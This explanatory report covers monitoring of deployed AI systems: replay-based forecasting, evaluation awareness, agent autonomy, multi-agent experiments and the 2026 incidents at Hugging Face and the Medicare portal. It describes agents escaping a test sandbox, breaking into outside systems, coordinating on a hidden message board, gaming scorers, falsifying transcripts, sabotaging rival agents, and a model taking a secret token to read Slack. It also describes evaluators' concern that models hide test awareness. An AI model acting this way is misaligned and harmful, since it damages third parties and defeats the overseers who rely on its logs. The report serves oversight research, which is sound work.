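A chat reply is easy to replay because it is mostly text. A coding agent's work is harder to replay because it may involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI can't safely let an unreleased model repeat the work on live systems, since it might cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, such as deleting data or leaking passwords.

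Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. They replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. When the new model runs a command, this simulator predicts what the computer would have returned. It can draw on the original session, a copy of the code from that point in the session, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. If the new model runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any error.

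To check how realistic the simulations were, the team showed a model a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the model mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all four sources, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

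OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one of Astra's flagged runs, an employee asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

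Chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 34 to 73, so Astra probably behaved better in the simulation. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about use by its own staff, since outside customers give Codex different work. The judge picked Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was also less convincing than before.

### Does the model notice the replay?

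*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5.2 to classify sessions as real use or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) for remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

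| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real use often involved homework or users who were trying out the model for themselves.

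This is strong evidence that replays look more natural than traditional tests. But in the experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable new model might notice that they don't sound like its own.

The results for Astra are less reassuring. In the Codex replay, it showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. That 9.6% is about 5,200 sessions, far more than the 34 with serious flags. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also reports that metagaming rates were almost identical in the replay and in real use.

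Removing those tasks helps only if models mention their suspicions. Transformer, an AI news publication, points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models, so its true awareness of being tested may be higher than the measured rate. The same trend could also make the grader less reliable, because it often needs the chain of thought to tell deliberate deception from an honest mistake. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra with its own scenarios, found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

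METR (2026) raised a related worry when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. If a future model appears to misbehave much less, it may have become better behaved or learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which with traditional tests before release, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A replay doesn't solve this problem, because the forecast and the check after release use the same grader. If a model deceives the grader both times, a forecast of almost no misbehaviour would appear accurate.

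### Can outsiders do the same?

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's private traffic, but anyone can download WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models and compared the resulting rates with the real ones. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, versus 1.75 for recent private traffic. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

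*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined the same approach with two more models. When given WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the dataset is older than the behaviour. But the estimates were imprecise, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In six categories related to agents and tools, such as lying about tool results, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. This isn't surprising, as about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

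Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Without the reasoning, the grader can identify a confident answer but often can't determine whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and found almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the concern remains.

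WildChat is good enough for a rough audit of ordinary chat, but it can't replace the company's own data. Only OpenAI could measure how far off the estimates were. An outsider who replays WildChat with another company's model doesn't know whether the estimates are off by a factor of 2 or 20. To forecast how a model will behave, the outsider would also need access to it before its release.

### The users were answering the old model

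Every user message in a replay was written by someone talking to the old model. If people respond differently to the new model, the forecast will be wrong even if the grader and simulation are perfect, because the replay combines the new model's failure rates with the old mix of requests.

Suppose people confide more in a warmer new model, so personal advice grows from 1% to 10% of requests, as in the earlier example. The replay would predict 12 bad answers per 10,000 when the real rate was 29, which is too low by a factor of about 2.4. Performative prediction describes this problem. If a use doesn't exist yet, its share of past traffic is zero, so it adds nothing to the forecast, however badly the new model handles it.

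Williams and colleagues partly tested how much this matters by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic as well as on GPT-5.2's. The difference between the two replays shows the effect of different conversations. The difference between GPT-5.4's self-replay and its real rate shows the error caused by the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, which ran the model through different software from the live service. OpenAI has since fixed this. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

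That is encouraging for the releases they studied. But the GPT-5.4 conversations came from the second and third weeks after release, when people had had little time to change their habits, and the two models were similar. The result can't show what happens after six months, or when a new model can do something that the old one couldn't. Williams and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

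A single model's rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than rates typically differed between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The team suggests predicting from the most recent traffic, which should help account for the effects of news and seasons, but not for how people will react to a model they haven't used.

Another approach is to simulate the users too. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they tried replaying several turns, but those experiments were preliminary. OpenAI also runs tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which simulated users respond to what the new model writes. These tests can reveal failures that develop over a long conversation, but they can't forecast how the new model will behave either, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult.

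### Measuring the difference in a staged release

Developers can measure how users really react to a new model once some of them have it. Suppose OpenAI gives the new model to a random 1% of users while everyone else keeps the old one. OpenAI then takes conversations from both groups in the same week and has the new model answer the final message in each. If the new model fails more often on messages from the 1%, those users have changed what they ask or how they ask it. News and holidays affect both groups alike, so they can't explain the difference.

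On a service with 100 million replies a day, the 1% group would receive a million. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about 100 times a day, so the company could notice a 1.5-fold error within days. A behaviour with a rate of one in 200,000 would appear about five times a day, and the company would need weeks to get a useful estimate.

The comparison should continue after the first week, because trust and dependence take time to develop. OpenAI could repeat it after one, four and twelve weeks, and track the length of conversations and the share of requests that fit no existing topic. It would have to keep some users on the old model for all twelve weeks, which is commercially awkward when a competitor has just released something better. New tools need a separate stage, in which a small group could try them first. The next replay could then include that group's conversations,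 which would contain uses missing from older traffic.

OpenAI already releases some models gradually. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI described starting with cautious safeguards and adjusting them as it learned from real use. Astra first had a period of restricted use inside the company. But the way OpenAI's engineers use a model doesn't predict well how a lonely teenager or a small law firm will use it. A company that can't safely release a model to everyone could still give it to a random selection of its approved customers, which would at least show how those customers adapt.

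## What changes when the deployed system is an agent?

A chatbot's bad advice can do little harm until a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistakes many times in a row before anyone reads its output. A monitor has to read an agent's whole trajectory to judge it, because a single message may show nothing wrong.

### A rejection with no harmful step

Suppose a logistics firm has 60 applicants for a planning job that starts in May. Its recruiter tells an AI system to invite the best five and turn down the rest. One of the system's two agents looks up each applicant online to confirm their work history. It opens a public page where one applicant, Marta, has written that her baby is due in June, and it notes "availability uncertain from June". The other agent receives only the first agent's notes. It ranks the applicants by skills and availability, puts Marta ninth instead of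 third, and sends her a rejection.

A classifier that checked each step separately would pass them all, because employers often look people up, noting availability is normal, and the email is courteous. But together the steps amount to rejecting a woman because she is pregnant, which is illegal in many countries. Marta has only the email, and she can't give the agents a thumbs-down because she never used them.

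The evidence is scattered:

| Who | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Both agents' requests, among millions of others | A reliable way to tell that the requests belong to one job |
| Search company and website | A search for Marta's name and a visit to her page | What the visitor did with the information |
| Email service | A polite rejection | The reason for it |
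| Logistics firm | Every step, if its software stores them | A reason to look |

The firm could use a model grader to review the whole job and check whether any legally prohibited factor affected the ranking. The firm could also delete the note about June, rerun the ranking, and see whether Marta moves back up to third.

A review at the end of the job would come too late for Marta, but a grader that rereads everything so far after each step has far more to read. In a 200-step job, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 steps, about 100 times as many as in one review at the end. Reviewing every 20 steps reduces the total to 1,100. The firm could also delay the few actions it can't undo, such as the 55 rejections, until a grader has read what led to them.

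Sometimes even a whole trajectory is too small a unit to monitor. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the divided tasks. Anderson cites research showing that monitoring each agent's trajectory separately fails when an attack is divided this way, and says that, to his knowledge, all current protocols monitor trajectories separately.

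### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public account of how people use agents. It draws on Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, and on 998,481 tool calls picked at random from its API. The API sample covers thousands of customers' products, but Anthropic had to analyse each call separately, with only the instructions and history that came with it.

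For Claude Code, the main measure of autonomy was turn length, the time the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it. Users may have learned to trust the tool with more ambitious work.

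Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, citing METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This is weak support because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the estimate isn't directly comparable to the autonomy people give models in practice. An agent might finish a five-hour human task in 20 minutes, and few people would want to leave an agent unsupervised on a task it fails half the time.

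People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble.

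That may be right, but the figures could have other explanations. The approval data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Interruptions are also only a rough measure of supervision. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. A later study by Anthropic found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, and few could read every action at that volume.

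Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. These counts don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

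### How risky are the actions?

For the API sample, Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10. Anthropic found that most calls were low-risk, and nearly half were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for it may be lower.

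Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the share of jobs that include an irreversible call could be much higher. If an agent made 100 calls per job and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of jobs would include at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that share. Anthropic can't calculate the real figure because it has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions. Sampling by call also gives more weight to long jobs, just as sampling by reply gives more weight to long conversations.

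Some groups of calls were riskier than average, including retrieving patients' medical records (4.4 out of 10) and moving reactive chemicals in laboratories (4.8). Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. It also suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security tests, and a customer may have staff who review an agent's work after it leaves the API. The model's provider can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger, and the tool's privacy rules prevent its researchers from reading the conversations to check.

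### Experiments with groups of agents

Agents increasingly work alongside other agents, and a model that does well alone may do badly in a group. Testing one agent at a time can miss this kind of failure. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private information that, when combined, pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups of other models did so in only 17–36%.

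In another experiment, Anthropic gave three instances of the same model access to one Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. None knew about the others at the start. Over four hours, the agents repeatedly undid one another's work. All the models tested soon treated the interference as deliberate and began to sabotage their rivals, in some cases with self-replicating malware.

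Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. More capable models weren't always more peaceful. Mythos agents often locked the others out before they reversed course and negotiated. A monitor that checked only the program's final state would have recorded a truce and missed the lockout.

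A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which programming language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their own users' instructions, although no one had authorised the agents to settle the matter by contest.

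Identical agents also tend to make identical choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, agents that were each only trying to get their own work done competed for limited computing capacity and sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents that set prices in a simulated market agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

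This similarity undermines statistics that treat each agent as a separate case. The formula used earlier for people in the same town also applies here. If 30 agents' decisions have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as two independent agents, because 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9. A thousand safe runs of one model in one situation are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand independent runs would be.

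All these results come from staged situations. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the rewriting experiment, but the 98% is a share of the conflicts it created, so it doesn't measure how often agents in customers' systems get into conflicts or resolve them. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Still, the experiments identify behaviour to look for in real logs, such as agents repeatedly reversing each other's changes.

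### Two breaches in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents affected outsiders in two cases during internal tests in June and July 2026. The cases show how well a developer with full access to its own logs could detect what its agents were doing. They can't be used to estimate how often customers' agents affect outsiders, because the tests were internal and the models lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products.

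In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In another case, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
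|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | June 19, Canberra time |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, which disclosed a breach on July 16 | OpenAI, in a later review of old runs |
| When OpenAI found out | Alert about its own systems on July 19; link to Hugging Face on July 20 | By August 12 |
| When OpenAI notified the victim | July 20 | September 10, by email |
| Delay from the start of the event to notification | 9 days | 83 days |
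| Public disclosure of OpenAI's role | July 21, by OpenAI | September 24, Australian time, by the Australian government |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report. The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that the Australian government released in November. The Prime Minister dated the access to June 18, probably because of the time difference.

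### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI's monitoring had produced several warnings before the breach. By late May, agents in training were leaving each other messages on an internal server that was only supposed to supply them with software. Around the same time, an internal team noticed one agent using the server for messages and some agents reaching the internet without permission.

On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the server, staff found that the agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

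Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, which seems fair. The monitoring worked at least twice, but staff treated each alarm as a separate technical problem, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. They would have been much more likely to recognise a pattern if they had seen the May, June and July events side by side.

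On July 17, before the two companies connected their investigations, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the breach.

OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never joined the message board.

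Agents that joined the message board were often stuck. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join. A monitor could therefore pay closer attention to agents that keep working on a task without making progress.

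The two investigations disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says they did it to find the solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could get it to pass them.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated by making it look as though they had run different commands. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR examined. Either way, a developer needs at least one record of an agent's actions that the agent can't edit.

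METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes otherwise.

Anderson thinks the group made its members behave worse, since some agents justified continuing by noting that others were doing the same. But he adds that an agent probably wouldn't have found the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The group may therefore have attracted misbehaving agents as well as encouraged them. Because copies of one model can fail together, he recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally from a different family.

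### The breach that nobody noticed for weeks

The Medicare case was much smaller, involving one agent and a portal without personal records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

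It is still a good example of why trajectories matter. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and then turned to the Medicare portal. The institute's logs could at most have shown a failed attempt, and Marles later described the contacts with its website as "entirely normal". Only OpenAI had the record connecting that failed attempt to the break-in at the Medicare portal.

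OpenAI found the connection almost eight weeks later, in a review of billions of agent test and training runs that it began after the Hugging Face breach. The government's own systems had detected nothing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the investigation will look into why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

Another four weeks passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for tips from the public. Staff read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

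Faster detection would have helped less than it should have, because neither side had a quick way to pass on the finding. A developer can't have a contact at every website its agents can reach, but it could at least call the national cybersecurity agency when the site belongs to a government.

### What OpenAI changed

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach.

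The most important change for monitoring is wider coverage. OpenAI had mostly monitored its own staff's use of coding agents, not its research runs. According to its technical report, it has extended monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload where a model has access to tools. The monitors check the model's available reasoning, tool actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security. A model's written reasoning can omit or misrepresent what led to an action, so monitors can't rely on it alone.

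OpenAI wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alarms page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

This rule would probably have made more difference in June than a better sensor, because the on-call team knew about the activity and let it continue. How much work the rule creates depends on how often the monitors page staff by mistake. Suppose they review 10 million runs a day. One false page per million runs would mean 10 pages a day, which a large team could handle. One per 100,000 would mean 100 pages and up to 50 hours of work a day, and people would soon be tempted to dismiss them. The cascades described earlier for chat can reduce this load.

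OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the company made the claim after it knew what had happened. A stronger test would be to hide new kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary runs and see how many the monitors detect.

OpenAI also tested how much its product safeguards matter by running ExploitGym with the software and system prompt from Codex. Models broke into systems outside the task less than 1% as often as they did with the simpler set-up OpenAI uses for research. These preliminary results suggest that the risk from ordinary customer use is much lower than July's events imply, but also that a model's behaviour can change drastically when a deployer replaces the software around it.

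The review of old runs continued to uncover problems, and in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour by its agents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that by December the Australian government had accepted all the recommendations of its own review, including a duty for AI companies to report such incidents immediately. The government plans to put the recommendations into law in 2027.

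### Labels for agents

Much of the difficulty in these cases came from logs that nobody could connect. An agent identifier is a label attached to each of an agent's requests. A website could use it to learn that the visitor is an AI agent, which company runs the agent, which job the request belongs to, and whom to contact about a problem. If companies stored the same label in their logs, they could combine their records of the agent's activity when something went wrong. Anthropic cites 2024 work by Chan and colleagues on how identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring could make agents more visible.

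With such a label, an investigator could connect the visit to Marta's page with the ranking and the rejection. Anthropic could count jobs instead of calls and find out what share of jobs include an irreversible action. If the Medicare portal's operators had been checking their logs, they could have seen that the visitor they kept refusing was an OpenAI agent and called the company in June.

Identifiers are less useful against an agent that has escaped its restrictions. An agent that labels its own requests can omit the label or copy someone else's. The developer's network could instead add a cryptographically signed label to every outgoing request, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face also went through other companies' services, where the label might have been lost. Anyone running an open-weight model could choose not to label its requests. Websites could refuse automated visitors without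 a label, though this would also shut out harmless programs and small developers.

The main objection is privacy, because a label that links an agent's steps also links the activities of its user. Suppose Ines, who wrote to the railway earlier, has an agent renew her epilepsy prescription, apply for jobs and look up a trade union. If every request carries the same permanent label, anyone with access to the shared record can learn things she would never tell an employer. Leaving out her name protects her only partly, because the combination of services she uses may identify her, as a combination of topic labels could.

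Giving each job a new random label would prevent most of this. Each company would keep its own log, and investigators could combine the logs only for a particular job and with a good reason, such as a confirmed break-in. But changing labels would make it harder to spot someone who divides a harmful project into many small jobs, as the hacking group did with Claude. The developer could keep a private list of which labels belong to which account and search it for abuse. Outsiders would then have to trust the developer to search the list and report what it found.

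## Who else can see the evidence, and what must developers collect and share?

Suppose the logistics firm that rejected Marta had bought its hiring system from a software company, which had built it on a large developer's model. The firm has the ranking, the software company has some technical logs, and the developer has the requests, if it kept them. The authority that enforces equality law has none of this evidence until somebody brings it a case.

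### How a complaint gets lost

Pratt and Tanjaya wrote *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025) for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. They describe the route that a report of bias may have to take. A user notices the problem, documents it and tells the application developer, who verifies the report and passes it to the model provider. The provider may then have to analyse its model.

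Marta may never start this process, because her rejection email doesn't mention AI. Suppose the product has unfairly turned down 1,000 applicants at many firms, and 50 of those applicants complain. If the firms forward one complaint in five to the software company, which forwards one in five of those to the developer, the developer receives two. They probably arrive without the search results and notes that would explain the rankings.

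These numbers are invented, but each company does have reasons not to pursue a complaint. The firm's lawyers will see a possible lawsuit. The software company can blame the model, and the developer can blame the software company's instructions. Pratt and Tanjaya heard about this "finger-pointing" throughout their work and attribute it to the lack of agreement on who is responsible for what.

Statistics could reveal the bias even if nobody complained, but only to someone with records from many firms. Suppose 10% of applicants usually get an interview, but only 7% of those whose web pages mention a pregnancy or a small child. If each firm has 60 applicants, three of them in this group, an investigator would need records from about 200 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The software company may have that many customers, but its contracts may not let it combine their data. It also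 doesn't know which applicants belong to the group. Pregnancy counts as health data under EU privacy law, so most firms will have avoided recording it.

### Where developers can't look

Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer deletes their requests and answers almost immediately. The developer can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives and keep only the result. But it can't re-examine old requests when a new question comes up, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by re-examining old runs.

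Other customers keep logs but don't share them. Privacy rules and fear of competitors hold them back, and often they have no contract that would let them share the information. The developer of the model behind the hiring product can tell that the requests concern job applicants, but not which of them the firms interviewed.

If the software company had run an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer wouldn't have seen even the requests. Pratt and Tanjaya think developers of open-weight models currently have no technically feasible way to monitor usage logs. They also note that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called it an "open question" how to monitor open models without harming the people who build on them.

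Developers of open-weight models can still learn something from several places:

- **Download counts.** These show interest but measure use badly. A company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while an automated test downloads the same model every night.
- **Cloud hosts.** A large host could report the volume of requests by region or industry without revealing any conversations.
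- **Modified versions.** People often publish the models they have adapted. A popular version with the refusals removed tells the developer which safeguard people wanted gone.
- **Public complaints.** Bug reports, forum posts and code repositories show what people are building and where it fails.
- **The developer's own service.** Many of these developers also run a chatbot or an API. They can study that traffic, though its users may differ from people who run the model themselves.
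- **Fingerprints.** A developer can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If the hiring product gives that answer, an investigator knows which model is inside it.

Open weights also let outsiders test a model without anyone's permission. A researcher can download the model and have it rank thousands of invented applicants who differ only in whether a web page about them mentions a baby. This would measure the model's bias, but not how many real people lost interviews because of it.

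### What companies publish

For the Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya looked for evidence of documentation practices at 12 model providers in November 2024. Seven offered open models and five restricted access to theirs.

| Providers with the practice | Examples |
|---|---|
| None | Tools for sharing logs with trusted outsiders; systematic reports of incidents to a third party |
| One to three, or only partly | Usage statistics by region, sector or purpose; summaries of incidents and rule violations; effects on labour |
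| Four to six | Monitoring for incidents and rule violations; disclosure of outside researchers' access |
| Seven or more | A way for users to give feedback; commitments to fund research on effects on society |

Of the 17 practices rated, 11 fell into the top two rows. The companies were collecting much more than they shared, and they had made the clearest progress where they had a business reason to act, such as asking for feedback that could help train a model. The review covered only whether each practice existed, not how good it was. It is also two years old, and outsiders have since studied a company's usage data in at least one case, Anthropic's 2026 pilot with three research groups.

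Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, and the use and impact of models were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers also changed the indicators between those editions, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive.

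Vague answers earn no credit in the index. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's statement that its training data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, but notes that exactly how OpenAI acquired the data remains unclear. An equality authority would learn about as little from a statement that "businesses use our models in recruitment".

### What the law requires

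Most rules that apply now or will soon deal with failures, and few require anyone to measure how a system affects people when it appears to work.

| Rule | Status | Main duty | Must anyone measure effects on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | From December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Monitor a high-risk system throughout its life | Partly |
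| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Monitor the most capable general-purpose models; report serious incidents | Partly, for large-scale risks |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Report critical safety incidents | No |
| New York State, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, amendment to the Human Rights Act | In force since January 1, 2026 | Employers must not use AI with a discriminatory effect, and must tell people they use it | No, though a violation depends on the effect |
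| New York City, Local Law 144 | The city has enforced it since July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools | Yes |

Under the EU's AI Act, the software company in Marta's case is the "provider" of the hiring system and the logistics firm is its "deployer". Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. The Act's requirements cover risks to fundamental rights, so a provider would have good reason to look for bias. But Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and it creates no general duty for the logistics firm to hand over its interview records. Without those records, the provider can't calculate who loses out.

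The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the provider might have to report Marta's rejection if it heard of it. It is more likely to hear because the Act will also require the firm to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

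None of this helps Marta yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to the dates in the table. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it has no effect until those dates either.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must track and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its suggested monitoring methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, talks with affected groups, searches of public forums and code repositories, and analysis of logs in ways that protect privacy. Developers who sign the Code must also give independent evaluators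 free access to their models for this monitoring. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or fundamental rights.

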